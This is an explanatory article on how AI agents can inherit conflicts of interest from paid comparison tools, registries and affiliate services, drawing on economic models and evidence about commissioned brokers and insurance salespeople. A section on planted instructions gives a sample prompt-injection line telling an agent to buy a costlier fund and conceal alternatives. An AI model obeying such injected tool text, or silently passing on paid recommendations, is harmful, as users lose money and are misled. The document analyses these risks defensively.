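# Inherited conflicts of interest when AI agents rely on paid advisers, sponsored tools and affiliate services

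## How a seller's payment can reach a user through an AI agent

An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out a task for a user by choosing and taking steps. These steps can include calls to services that other companies run, which developers call tools. Some tools earn money from the sellers whose products they list or recommend, and when an agent relies on such a tool, the seller's payment can affect what the agent tells the user or buys on the user's behalf. The agent then inherits the tool's conflict of interest, which can happen even if nobody who built or offered the agent wanted it or knew about it.

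According to *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), chatbots and agents run on the same kind of model, but a chatbot returns text and waits for the next prompt, while an agent takes a goal and decides how to pursue it. For a holiday, a chatbot drafts an itinerary, while an agent can search the booking sites, weigh prices against what it knows of the user's tastes, and pay with a stored card. Some agents pause for approval before every action, and others finish the whole job unsupervised. Since early 2025, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and several other companies have put agents into their browsers and apps. The company that offers an agent to users is its deployer, whether or not it also trained the underlying model.

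### What happens in a tool call

A language model on its own only produces text. To look up a price or place an order it needs other software to act on what it writes. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, illustrates the exchange with a question about the weather in Paris:

1. The deployer's application sends the model the user's question along with a list of available tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description of what it does, and the inputs it accepts.
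2. The model reads the list, picks a weather tool, and writes a structured request with "Paris" as the location.
3. The application runs the request and collects the result, say 25 degrees Celsius.
4. The application sends that result back to the model, together with everything that came before.
5. The model answers the user, or asks for another tool call, in which case the cycle repeats.

Where the task calls for an action, such as a purchase, one of the later calls performs it.

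The model reads a tool's description beforehand and the result afterwards, but, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, it never receives the code that runs in between. This hardly matters for a weather tool. But if a service ranks mortgages, a careful customer would want to inspect the ranking formula, which stays on the provider's computers.

Most agents and tools need a common format for these exchanges, and the most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched in November 2024 and a Linux Foundation body now manages. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits in July 2026. A provider sets up a server that offers one or more tools. The agent's software gets the list of tools from the server, shows it to the model, and passes the model's requests back to the server. Model Context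 Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that covers tool calls, lists what a tool's definition contains: a name, a display title, a description, icons, the format of the inputs and outputs, and optional notes on how the tool behaves. None of these fields records who pays the provider. The standard recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but a user who approves a request to a fund-comparison service can't tell from the request how the service makes money. Genasci Smith and colleagues observe that MCP and similar protocols specify how agents connect to tools but create no obligation of loyalty to the user.

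A tool registry is a directory where providers list their tools, with descriptions that agents read when choosing. Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server* argues that without a registry, developers would have to find, evaluate and configure each server by hand. The MCP project opened its own registry as a preview in September 2025. The entries are self-reported, and Model Context Protocol (2025) listed spam, malicious code and impersonation among the grounds for removing one. The registry checks that a publisher controls the account or web domain in the server's name. Beyond that, Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes the listings as "deliberately unopinionated" and leaves ratings and selection to the marketplaces that draw on them. GitHub's own registry sorts servers by community activity and by the stars that GitHub members award. A comparison service that takes commissions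 would pass all these checks if it registered under its real name and ran clean code.

### Payments and the conflicts they create

A conflict of interest arises when someone who advises or acts for another person gains from a choice that may be worse for that person. For example, a garage has a conflict if it inspects cars and earns its money from the repairs it recommends. The incentive creates the conflict, even if the mechanic is honest. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Bulletin* (2022) defines a conflict for investment firms as an interest that might incline the firm, "consciously or unconsciously", to give advice that is not disinterested. It adds that every broker-dealer and investment adviser has at least some conflicts. The bulletin's definition suits software because it does not depend on anyone's intentions.

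Several kinds of payment create these conflicts. A commission is a payment from a seller to an adviser or intermediary when a customer buys. For example, an insurer pays a broker a percentage of the premium on a new home policy. Revenue sharing continues after the sale. A fund company may pay a brokerage a small percentage each year of the money the brokerage's customers keep in its funds. An affiliate fee goes to a website or service that sends a customer to a seller, such as a blogger's site that reviews a tent and links to a shop, which pays the blogger when readers buy through the link. In a sponsored placement, the seller pays for a position in a list or an answer, as hotels do to appear at the top of a booking site's results.

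People do not always recognise these payments. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) notes in its guidance on endorsements that some readers know about commissions on a blogger's links and others do not. Payment is even harder to spot in a ranking that claims to be neutral. The FTC brought a case against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, alleging that it gave higher rankings and ratings to companies that paid for them and falsely told visitors that advertisers' payments did not affect its information. The operators settled. If an agent had consulted such a site for a user who wanted a student loan, it would have received the paid rankings as ordinary data.

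A conflict is direct when the agent's own deployer gains from the biased choice. Genasci Smith and colleagues imagine a travel agent program that books an expensive affiliated hotel without telling the user about cheaper, better-reviewed ones. Now suppose the deployer has no tie to any hotel, but the hotel-search tool its agent calls takes a fee from that hotel's chain. The user ends up in the same room at the same price, but the conflict is inherited from the tool. Because the bias doesn't come from the deployer's own policy, the deployer would have to find out how the tool's provider makes money and then either change tools or teach its agent to give less weight to the tool's results. Both kinds of conflict are present if the search tool passes part of its fee to the deployer.

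In what economists call the principal-agent problem, a person delegates a task to someone whose motives differ from their own. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, applies this problem to AI systems that delegate to one another. It says that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda. Its concern is that in long chains, where A delegates to B and B to C, each agent carries out any request that breaks no firm rule, so small misunderstandings of the original purpose spread down the chain. An inherited conflict travels in the opposite direction, when C has an interest of its own and B, which has none, passes C's answer up to A.

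### An invented example, and where bias can enter

In a hypothetical case, a user asks an agent where to invest $50,000. The agent's deployer earns nothing from the user's choice, but the agent calls a fund-comparison tool run by another company, and a fund family pays that company. The family's fund charges 0.60% a year, while an equivalent fund from a competitor charges 0.10%. The tool recommends the more expensive fund, the agent repeats the recommendation, and the user follows it. On $50,000, the user pays $300 a year instead of $50 and gets nothing for the extra $250.

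The average loss across many such users depends on the pass-through rate, which is the share of cases in which the agent passes on a tool's biased recommendation or acts on it. Whether any company in the chain has a legal duty to treat the user better is a separate question.

Bias can enter at four points, and it helps to keep them apart because the agent has different information at each.

A seller's payment can affect which tool the agent calls. The registry may list a dozen fund-comparison tools, and an agent that picks one whose provider is paid by a seller may never consult the others. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) examined the listings of 367,174 MCP tools and found many that did the same job, including 169 entries all named "send_email". In its trials, a listing's wording, input layout and position all affected which tool a model selected,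 although every candidate could do the work. A provider that earns a commission on each sale therefore has a good reason to spend money on its listing.

*What the tool's catalogue leaves out.* A comparison service can return only the funds in its database, which may include only funds that pay to be listed. Investment firms that recommend only their own products or another limited range present the same problem, and broker-dealers must disclose such limits, according to the SEC bulletin. In the example, the 0.10% fund may be missing from the database. Everything in the tool's result would still be true, but the agent would not find the better fund however carefully it compared the listed ones. It could notice the gap only if it already knew roughly what such a fund should cost or looked elsewhere.

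*Payment can affect how the tool ranks and describes what it returns.* Here both funds appear, but the expensive one is first, with a "top pick" badge and a warm paragraph about its managers, while the cheap one is ninth. The FTC alleged this practice at LendEDU. An agent can resist it more easily than an omission. If the result includes both funds' charges, the agent can overrule the ranking, provided that it treats the ranking as the provider's opinion and calculates the difference in charges itself.

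Deployers can tell an agent what to favour in its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages. OpenAI advises developers to use it to describe when, and when not, to call each tool. A deployer that takes money from a fund family could write a preference for that family into the prompt, which would be a direct conflict of interest. The deployer in the example has no such motive, but it might still instruct the agent to use one comparison tool for all investment questions because the tool is fast or costs little to run. Every user who asks such a question would then be exposed to that tool's conflict.

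A remedy at one of these points may have no effect at another. An agent can undo a paid ranking by re-sorting every list by price, but re-sorting cannot add a fund that the catalogue never contained.

### Mistaken tools and planted instructions

A comparison tool could also recommend the 0.60% fund by mistake, perhaps because its record of the competitor's charges is out of date, and the user would lose the same $250. But outdated data can help or hurt any fund, and a provider normally wants to know about its errors. Paid bias always favours the payer, and the provider would lose income by correcting it. Technical checks are also better at catching mistakes than paid bias. MCP has a flag for failed calls, so a model that has asked for a flight on a past date can see the problem and try again. Software can also test whether a result has the promised format. A paid recommendation passes both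 tests because the call succeeds and the result is correctly formatted. Asking a second tool is a sound precaution against error, but it guards against paid bias only if the same fund family does not also pay the second tool.

Paid recommendations pose a different danger from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, hoping that the model will obey them and, say, leak the user's data. In the fund example, an injected line might tell the agent to buy the expensive fund at once and not mention the alternatives. The agent should ignore such a line, because it should not treat a tool's result as an instruction. A paid recommendation contains no hidden instructions, so a filter that looks for them will not catch it. The agent asked for the recommendation, the registry has checked the provider's name, and the payment may be lawful and even disclosed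 somewhere on the provider's website. MCP does require an agent's software to distrust a tool's notes about its own behaviour unless they come from a trusted server, but a deployer can know who runs a server without knowing who pays them.

Some cases fall in between. A provider might write in its tool's description that agents should always consult the tool first on investment questions. That is both an advertisement and an openly stated instruction to the model. OpenAI's system inserts tool descriptions into the system message, so the model would receive this instruction alongside the deployer's.

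## What economic theory predicts about paid advice passed along a chain

Economists have modelled payments to advisers since at least the 1970s, at first for estate agents and doctors and later for financial brokers. In these models, a customer who cannot judge a product listens to an adviser who takes money from the seller. An AI agent is in the customer's position when it calls a tool that earns money from sellers, and it becomes the user's adviser when it reports back. How much bias reaches the user depends on how strongly the payment skews the tool's recommendation and how far the agent corrects for it.

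### How a commission moves a recommendation

Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, place an adviser between a customer and two firms, A and B. One firm's product suits the customer better, and only the adviser has evidence about which. Each firm offers a commission, payable if its product sells, and then sets a price. The adviser also loses something when a customer ends up with the wrong product, whether through a fine, a lost licence or plain concern for the customer. Under these assumptions the adviser recommends A whenever the probability that A is the better match exceeds a cutoff:

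cutoff = 1/2 − (A's commission − B's commission) / (2 × adviser's loss from a bad match)

With equal commissions, the cutoff is 50% and the advice is unbiased. Suppose instead that A pays the adviser $100 more than B, and a bad match costs the adviser $500. The cutoff falls to 40%, so the adviser recommends A to some customers for whom B is probably the better match. If A paid $500 more, the adviser would recommend A to everyone and the advice would carry no information.

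Only the difference between the two firms' commissions biases the advice, so competition can cancel the bias. Two firms with the same costs end up paying the same commission, and the advice stays unbiased however large that commission is. If one firm can make its product more cheaply, it earns more on each sale, outbids the other and wins more recommendations. Up to a point this is efficient, since customers for whom the two products are almost equally suitable should get the one that costs less to make. Inderst and Ottaviani show that mandatory disclosure lowers both commissions but lowers the cheaper producer's more. Disclosure therefore helps when advisers care little about suitability and does harm when they already care a lot.

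"Efficient" here refers to the total gain to firms, adviser and customer. Each firm in the model charges as much as its customers will pay, so customers gain nothing from the improvement. The favourable result also doesn't fit the fund example in the previous section, where one fund family pays the comparison tool and the cheaper competitor pays nothing. No competing commission offsets the family's payment, and the family's margin comes from a high charge instead of low costs, so its willingness to pay for recommendations doesn't indicate that its fund is good.

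### Wary and naive buyers

Customers in that model understand the adviser's incentives. Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *How (not) to pay for advice*, study a market where some do not. One firm sells an advanced product and can pay the adviser a commission on it. The alternative is a basic product, sold at cost, that suits the average customer better. Customers don't see the commission, but wary ones infer it from the price, reasoning that a firm with a high margin will pay a lot for a recommendation. Naive customers assume the advice is unbiased whatever the price.

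Wary customers will not pay full value for advice they expect to be slanted, so the firm and the adviser gain nothing by slanting it. The firm sells the product at cost, which removes its reason to pay a commission, and the adviser charges an open fee that the two can share. With naive customers, advice is free, the product is expensive, and the firm pays its whole margin as commission. The profit from raising the price further depends on the gap between how often these customers expect the adviser to recommend the advanced product and how often the adviser does. On average, naive customers would be better off not asking for advice.

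When a market has both wary and naive customers, the wary ones can protect the naive ones. If the firm has to make everyone the same offer and enough customers are wary, it makes the honest offer. This protection fails if the firm can offer two deals at once, because wary customers choose the open fee and naive customers accept the "free" advice. Similarly, if an AI tool provider returned one ranking to careful agents and another to credulous ones, the careful agents would protect only their own users.

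The same paper contains the best argument for commissions. Suppose that a specialised product suits 25% of customers (again an illustrative figure) and that finding out which ones takes work. Without a commission, an adviser can recommend the basic product to everyone, do no research and be right three times out of four. A moderate commission gives the adviser a reason to investigate who needs the specialised product. With these numbers, that incentive is strongest when the commission equals half the adviser's loss from a bad match. Above that level it weakens, and once the commission equals the whole loss, the adviser recommends the specialised product to everyone without investigating. A ban on commissions could therefore worsen advice on complicated products, even for buyers who understand the adviser's incentives. But this is a weak defence of a paid fund-comparison tool, because funds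 publish their charges and a program can read them easily.

In this model, disclosure works by making naive customers wary, which it can do only if they notice it. A statement on a provider's website would not help an agent that reads only the tool's description and results.

Even fully wary buyers can receive bad recommendations. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) assumes that buyers are fully rational and that the firm announces its recommendation policy in advance. Flexible buyers value the product the same in any case, say at $80, while picky buyers value it at, say, $110 if it matches their taste and $30 if it does not. If picky buyers are a small enough share of the market, the firm does best to recommend the product to every well-matched picky buyer and to 60% of the badly matched ones. A recommended product is then worth $80 on average to a picky buyer, so the firm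 can sell to both groups at that price. Picky buyers do not overpay on average, but those with a bad match regret the purchase. A rule that forbids such recommendations can backfire, because the firm may raise its price to $110 and stop selling to flexible buyers.

### Advisers who must also find customers

*Misselling through Agents* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2009) models a firm whose salesperson has to find customers and then tell each one whether the product is suitable. The firm can't observe the salesperson's effort, so if no sale results, it can't distinguish a lazy salesperson from an honest one who advised against buying. A high commission encourages the salesperson to look for customers but also tempts them to recommend the product to anyone they find. To hold the advice to a given standard, the firm has to add a salary, which the salesperson forfeits if a sale turns out to be unsuitable.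 Honest advice costs the firm money, so the firm tolerates more misselling than an owner who sold in person would.

The standard of advice falls as customers become harder to find, because the firm then has to pay a higher commission. More competition between sellers can therefore make advice worse. Larger penalties and better checks after the sale raise the standard, as does having one person find customers and another advise them.

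The fund family corresponds to the firm in this model, and the tool's provider to the salesperson. A provider in a crowded registry has to get an agent to call its tool before it can recommend anything, and a commission has to pay for that effort too. A provider whose tool a deployer has already selected does not face the same pressure. The analogy is loose, because the firm in the model pays a penalty for unsuitable sales, while a fund family might pay none for what an independent website recommends. But without a penalty, the family has even less reason to care about the quality of the advice.

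### Intermediaries that send people the long way round

A paid tool can also profit from the order in which it shows products. *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007) starts with the examples of supermarkets that put milk at the back of the store and magazines that place the table of contents among advertisements. Its model has one intermediary and two stores. Each shopper would get more from one of the stores but doesn't know which, and every visit takes time. The intermediary knows which store is better for each shopper, and it earns money from each visit.

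An intermediary that sends a shopper to the wrong store first can earn twice, because the shopper may buy something there and then continue to the right one. But shoppers who expect detours get less out of the service, and the least patient stop using it. The intermediary diverts people when the extra visits bring in more than the lost shoppers would have. If search costs are evenly distributed among shoppers, diversion is profitable when the intermediary earns more, on average, from the stores that people like less. The fund tool meets this condition because it earns nothing from the 0.10% fund. The published article, *Why do intermediaries divert search?* (2011), gives another motive, which is that diversion lets an intermediary influence stores' prices.

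In the model, competition for shoppers' trust limits the bias only because people know how reliable the service is before they use it. Hagiu and Jullien point out that if people could not observe this, the intermediary would always gain by making the service a little less accurate, and shoppers who understood the incentive would expect nothing better than chance. An agent cannot inspect a provider's ranking formula, so its situation is closer to that of shoppers who cannot observe reliability, unless someone keeps a record of how the tool's past recommendations turned out.

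*Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation, and Platform Competition*, a later paper by Hagiu and Jullien, finds that platforms that charge users for access have weaker incentives to divert them. This agrees with the result for wary customers, who pay an open fee and get unbiased advice. Both results are reasons to prefer tools that charge the deployer or the user over tools that are free to call and funded by sellers.

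### How far a careful listener should move

An agent that knows or suspects that a tool has a conflict still has to decide how much weight to give its recommendation. Psychologists call this kind of discounting vigilance. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, describe a speaker who picks a statement for its effect on what the listener will do. The speaker values a mixture of two rewards:

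speaker's goal = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's own reward

The speaker cares only about the listener when λ = 1 and only about themselves when λ = 0. The listener uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to infer λ and both people's rewards from the speaker's statement. For each possible combination of these three, the listener multiplies how likely the speaker would have been to make the statement by how plausible the combination was beforehand.

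A payment weakens a recommendation because it gives another possible reason for the praise, an effect statisticians call explaining away. Praise for a credit card suggests that the card is good, but a referral bonus would account for the praise even if the card were poor. In simulations by Oktar and colleagues, a listener who believes that the speaker is wholly self-interested ignores the statement, but an altruistic speaker keeps the listener's trust even when a bonus is at stake.

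They also ran an experiment in which 77 American adults imagined a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommending a card. Participants rated the card lower as the speaker's bonus rose from nothing to $10, $100 and $1,000, but the drop was smaller when they considered the speaker more altruistic. For strangers, the ratings fell below the neutral point. The study used a single hypothetical scenario, and the researchers compared the direction of the effects with their model's predictions without fitting the model to the data. A later section covers tests of whether language models also discount paid recommendations.

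The fund example shows what the reasoning implies in numbers, all of them illustrative. Suppose the agent has four candidate funds and no reason to prefer any, so the prior chance that the sponsored fund is best for the user is 25%. The tool always recommends this fund when it is best, and because of the payment it also recommends it 60% of the time when it is not. Bayes' rule gives:

chance that the fund is best = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60) = 0.25 / 0.70 ≈ 36%

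The recommendation is worth something, but the sponsored fund is still more likely than not to be the wrong choice. Now suppose the agent treats the tool as a neutral source that wrongly recommends the fund only 5% of the time:

chance that the fund is best = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.05) = 0.25 / 0.2875 ≈ 87%

Both agents read the same words and apply the same rule. They differ only in the false-recommendation rate they assume. The recommendation makes the sponsored fund the more likely choice only if that rate is below one third. If the tool recommends the fund every time, the agent should keep its estimate at 25%.

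The expected loss follows from the same figures. Suppose that the user loses the $250 a year of the earlier example whenever the sponsored fund is not best and the agent chooses it anyway. With a pass-through rate of 0.8, the loss is:

0.75 × 0.60 × 0.8 × $250 = $90 a year

If the agent checked charges itself and the pass-through rate fell to 0.2, the loss would be $22.50, but the tool would be just as biased as before.

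A chain can hide the source of a recommendation, a problem that does not arise with a single adviser. If the agent repeats the recommendation without naming the tool, the user may know that the deployer earns nothing from funds and reasonably assume an error rate of 5%. The user would then be 87% confident in the recommendation when the evidence supports only 36%. The user is right about the deployer and the agent has said nothing false, but the user has not been told that the recommendation came from the tool, which should have prompted caution.

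Theory suggests that adding an intermediary is unlikely, by itself, to make advice more informative. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators* (2022), each mediator can pass on or withhold what it received but cannot produce new information. *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* (2022) reports a similar result for cheap talk, in which statements are non-binding and don't directly affect anyone's payoff. Intermediaries there cannot improve the information that gets through when each party follows a fixed, non-random strategy. These assumptions fit an agent that only forwards a tool's answer, but not one that reads the funds' own fee schedules and so adds evidence from outside the chain.

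### What a second tool adds

The value of a second opinion depends on why the two tools might agree. Suppose the same fund family pays both tools, and they promote its fund in exactly the same cases. Once the first has recommended the fund, the second is certain to recommend it too, whether or not the fund is best. The second recommendation therefore adds no information, and the estimate should stay at 36%.

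If the second tool is just as biased but its bias is independent, the two will make the same false recommendation in only 0.60 × 0.60 = 36% of the cases where the fund is not best. Their agreement then gives:

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.36) = 0.25 / 0.52 ≈ 48%

| Evidence for the sponsored fund (illustrative) | Chance that it is best |
|---|---|
| None yet | 25% |
| One paid tool, 60% false recommendations | 36% |
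| The same, plus a second tool with the same payer and the same bias | 36% |
| The same, plus a second tool with an independent 60% bias | 48% |
| One tool with 5% false recommendations | 87% |

An agent needs six independently biased tools, all in agreement, to match one tool with a 5% error rate. Disagreement is also useful, because every tool is assumed to recommend the fund when it is best, so a single omission proves that it is not. If the agent considered the fund only when all six tools recommended it, and kept the pass-through rate of 0.8 in those cases, the expected loss would drop from $90 to about $7 a year. If the six tools shared one payer and one bias, the loss would remain $90.

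Mistaking copies for independent sources makes an agent overconfident. An agent that consulted five tools with the same payer and counted each as separate evidence would reach 81%, although it had learned nothing new after the first. To avoid this error, the agent needs to know who pays each tool.

Advisers with opposed biases are more useful than advisers with shared ones. A tool that takes money from a competing fund family has no reason to praise the sponsored fund, so its praise would be strong evidence. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) cites proofs by Krishna and Morgan and by Battaglini that several competing senders can reveal the whole truth even though each one's interests differ from the listener's. But according to *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion*, Li and Norman showed in 2018 that adding a sender can reduce the information revealed, for example when senders speak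 in turn instead of simultaneously.

### When cheap comparison helps, and when sharing spreads a bias

The older models assume that comparing products takes effort. In Hagiu and Jullien's model, shoppers who can search with very little effort visit both stores whatever the intermediary suggests, so the intermediary gains no extra visits by diverting them. An agent that can query twenty sources in a few seconds resembles these shoppers. It should weaken the effect of paid rankings wherever prices and quality are easy to check and the sources are not paid by the same party. Its advantage shrinks when quality becomes clear only after years, as with an insurer's treatment of claims, and disappears if no source lists the better product.

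Sellers will also adjust their prices. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, model a platform that hosts two of three competing products and earns commissions only on those two. Their AI agent sees all three products, knows the user's preferences and selects the best one. Human shoppers in the model pay too little attention to differences in quality, which holds prices down. The agent gives those differences full weight, so when the platform hosts the high- and middle-quality products, sellers can charge more for them. The platform's preferred AI design can leave consumers as a whole worse off than having no AI, so honest selection doesn't guarantee that users benefit. By contrast, *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a model by Ichihashi and Smolin in which an AI deliberately skews its recommendations to push a monopolist's price down.

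Agents may also have weaknesses of their own that sellers and platforms can exploit. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a market with six sellers, a platform and a shopping agent that favours products with high list positions, badges or certain kinds of description. The sellers and the platform learned by trial and error, without communicating. When only the platform learned, consumer surplus (the quality of the chosen product minus its price) fell by 27.0%. When only the sellers learned, it rose by 9.6%, because the better sellers could afford more persuasive listings and the platform still ranked by quality. When both learned, it fell by 37.1%. Sellers' manipulation harmed consumers only if the platform ranked entirely by payment, and helped them slightly at every mixture of payment and quality that Affonso tested. The shopping agent is a formula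 whose biases come from published measurements of language models, so the percentages depend on that formula and are not estimates for any real shop.

Affonso also argues that shared models make these weaknesses easier to exploit, because millions of users of the same model present a single predictable target, whereas a trick that works on one human shopper may fail on another. The simulation assumes this, since it contains only one kind of agent. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that different models gave the same products very different market shares, which is some evidence that the choice of model matters. The more users rely on one model, the more buyers a listing tuned to it will reach.

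Shared tools concentrate influence in a similar way. If a million users each lose the illustrative $90, the total is $90 million a year whether they rely on one comparison tool or on fifty equally biased ones. But with one tool, the fund family needs only one agreement to reach them all. A user who asks a friend's agent for a second opinion also gets no warning of the bias, because that agent uses the same tool and gives the same answer.

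## Market evidence on paid advisers and on those who relied on them

Brokers, insurance salespeople and investment advisers have earned commissions for decades, and researchers have used their filings, client accounts and sales talk to test how payment affects advice. The results mostly support the models' central prediction that payments change recommendations. They also show that many advisers who give costly advice follow it themselves, which the models leave out.

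### Payments to brokers and the money that follows

When an American investor buys a mutual fund through a broker, the fund often takes a one-off sales charge, called a front-end load, and passes most of it to the broker. Christoffersen, Evans and Musto (2013), in *What Do Consumers' Fund Flows Maximize?*, used US funds' reports to the SEC to study how these charges were divided between 1993 and 2009. Investors who bought through brokers independent of the fund family paid an average load of 2.77% of their investment, of which 2.30 percentage points went to the brokers.

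Because funds that pay brokers well may also differ from other funds in other ways, Christoffersen and colleagues estimated what each fund would normally pay, given its total load, size, past returns, fund family and other traits. They found that funds that paid more than this attracted more money. An extra dollar paid to brokers was associated with about $6.71 of new investment in a typical fund, and $14.20 where all the fund's brokers were independent. For brokers who worked for the fund's own family, higher payments were associated with slightly less new investment. Customers disliked high loads, so a fund that raised its load lost sales, but a fund that gave brokers a bigger share of the same load gained sales.

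The gap between independent and in-house brokers fits Inderst and Ottaviani's model, in which only the difference between competing commissions biases advice. An independent broker can compare offers from many fund families, while an in-house broker has few to compare. An AI tool that lists many sellers' products is in the independent broker's position. Its wide selection makes it more useful to customers but also gives more sellers a reason to bid for its recommendations.

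For each additional percentage point a fund paid to brokers, it returned 0.34 points less over the next year than others in its category. Among funds sold only by independent brokers, the estimate was about 0.50 points. Christoffersen and colleagues convert this into a loss of 1.13 points a year at the average payment of 2.3%. That conversion is questionable because the slope was measured on departures from the normal payment, but they apply it to the whole payment.

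Revenue sharing gave a different result. A typical agreement pays the brokerage 0.25% of a new investment, then 0.05% for each year the customer keeps it. Funds that shared more revenue attracted more money, but after accounting for load payments, the researchers found no clear link between revenue sharing and later returns. They suggest that the yearly payments give the broker a stake in how the investment does. If so, the stake is small, since a $1,000 loss on a $10,000 investment cuts the brokerage's yearly payment from $5 to $4.50. The result doesn't rule out harm, because the revenue-sharing sample was only about a tenth the size of the other one and the estimate still pointed towards lower returns.

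Edward Jones, a brokerage discussed in the same paper, was licensed to sell funds from more than 240 families, but 95% of its fund sales came from seven "preferred" groups, which paid it $82 million in revenue sharing. The case led to a $75 million fine in 2004. A deployer that checks only how many fund families a comparison tool covers would miss this kind of concentration.

All of this evidence comes from correlations across funds, so something unmeasured, such as heavy advertising, could raise both payments and sales. *The Effect of Advisors' Incentives*, which uses a Spanish investment firm's internal client records, raises the same concern about studies that compare whole products instead of individual clients. A cleaner test would compare products that are nearly identical except in what the buyer gets and what the broker earns.

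### Products that no informed buyer would choose

Egan (2014), in *Brokers vs. Retail Investors*, found such products in the market for reverse convertibles. These bonds pay a fixed rate of interest but may repay the buyer in a company's shares, at a loss, if the share price falls far enough. On 30 June 2008, JPMorgan Chase issued two one-year reverse convertibles at the same price. Both could repay the buyer in Microsoft shares, with the same trigger price and number of shares. They differed in the interest rate, 11.25% against 9.00%, and in the commission JPMorgan paid brokers.

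| On a $10,000 purchase | Better bond | Worse bond |
|---|---|---|
| Interest over the year | $1,125 | $900 |
| Broker's commission | $215 | $309 |

Customers bought more than ten times as much of the worse bond as of the better one. The broker earned $94 more for selling the worse bond, and the customer ended up $225 worse off, whatever happened to Microsoft's share price.

Among bonds issued in the United States between 2008 and 2012, Egan found more than 100 that could be compared in this way. Where both versions were on sale, customers bought 16% more of the worse one, and brokers earned 1.12 percentage points more for selling it. Switching to the better version would have raised customers' risk-adjusted returns by an average of 1.6 percentage points. The published paper, *Brokers versus Retail Investors* (Egan, 2019), covers only one-year bonds and reports that the typical commission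 on the worse bond is twice that on the better one. The typical buyer had a household income above $100,000 and a net worth of at least $250,000.

This setting isolates the broker's incentive unusually well. The issuer pays the commission and the two bonds cost the same, so only the broker has a reason to care about the commission. Customers' preferences can't explain purchases of the lower-rate bond, as they might explain choosing one fund company over another, because every buyer would have been better off with the higher rate.

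Customers could make this mistake only if they didn't know about the better bond. Egan fitted a model in which searching for products takes time and brokers choose what to show each customer. Egan estimated that the average customer spends the equivalent of $207 in time and delay to find a $10,000 investment, and that risk-adjusted returns would rise by 0.8 percentage points a year if brokers shared their customers' interests. Customers would still have to search, however. An AI agent could make searching much easier, since issuers must publish the terms and the broker's commission for each of these bonds, but it would have to check the issuers' documents as well as the results from a broker's tool.

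Term life insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period. Whole life insurance adds a savings component and costs far more for the same cover. In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, a study of the Indian market, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) calculate that a term policy plus a savings account can give over six times as much value as a whole life policy. Salespeople there earn much more from whole life. One bank's ceilings on first-year commission were 35% of the premium for whole life and 25% for term, and the whole life premium was itself much larger.

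The researchers trained people to visit insurance salespeople, describe their needs and ask for a recommendation. Salespeople gave the right advice in 9% of 60 pilot visits by customers who needed term insurance. In the main experiment, 5% of salespeople recommended only term insurance to such customers and 74% only whole life. One salesperson asked, "You want term: Are you planning on killing yourself?" Another told a visitor that term insurance was only for government employees.

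The few salespeople who recommended term insurance offered far more cover for a similar premium. Among visitors who asked for affordable cover and said they had heard good things about term insurance, the average term proposal was 2.3 million rupees of cover for about 31,000 rupees a year, compared with 522,000 rupees of cover for about 28,000 a year for whole life. The salespeople seem to have started from what the customer could pay each year and then proposed the product that paid them best within that budget.

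Whole life insurance can make sense for somebody who would never save otherwise, so the experiment had some visitors say that they lacked the discipline to save. The figures above are for the other visitors, who wanted low-cost cover. In their published 2017 article, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar still conclude that salespeople overwhelmingly recommended unsuitable, high-commission policies.

### Customers who arrive with a mistaken idea

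A knowledgeable adviser could be worth a commission by talking customers out of bad plans. To test whether advisers do this, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent them trained visitors with different portfolios and stories (*The Market for Financial Advice*, 2012). Some visitors wanted to buy whatever had recently gone up, a mistake that benefits advisers who earn money from trading and active funds. Others held a lot of their employer's stock or had a diversified portfolio of low-fee index funds, and an adviser would gain by changing either portfolio.

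Schoar's 2015 evidence to a congressional forum, *Middle Class Economics Forum*, describes more than 250 visits to advisers in the Boston area. Advisers encouraged index funds in 7.5% of the meetings and strongly pushed actively managed funds in half. They usually played down fees if they mentioned them at all. They tended to go along with a customer's mistake when it helped sell an expensive product, and tried to move customers out of low-cost, well-diversified portfolios that they should have left alone.

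The Indian salespeople were just as accommodating. The chance that their recommendation included some term insurance rose by 10 percentage points when a visitor mentioned having heard that it was a good product, nearly as much as the 12-point rise when the visitor described an actual need for it. Most of the increase came from salespeople who recommended a term policy in addition to a whole life policy, which let them keep the large commission while appearing to respond to the customer.

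More surprisingly, Anagol and colleagues found the same behaviour when the suitable product paid the higher commission. A salesperson who only wanted the biggest payment would have corrected a customer who wrongly preferred term insurance, but contradicting a customer may lose the sale. This matters for an AI agent that includes the user's opinion in its request to a tool. If the user has said that a certain fund looks good, a provider paid per sale has a reason to make its tool agree, and that agreement would look like independent support.

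### What competition and disclosure changed

Mentioning a rival helped in some cases. Half of the Indian visitors said their view came from another insurance salesperson and half said it came from a friend, which made no difference overall. But among customers who needed term insurance and wrongly believed in whole life, salespeople were about 10 percentage points more likely to include a term policy if they thought a competitor was involved. They were no more likely to recommend term insurance alone. Visitors who sounded knowledgeable about insurance were also about 10 points more likely to hear about term policies, again mostly as an addition.

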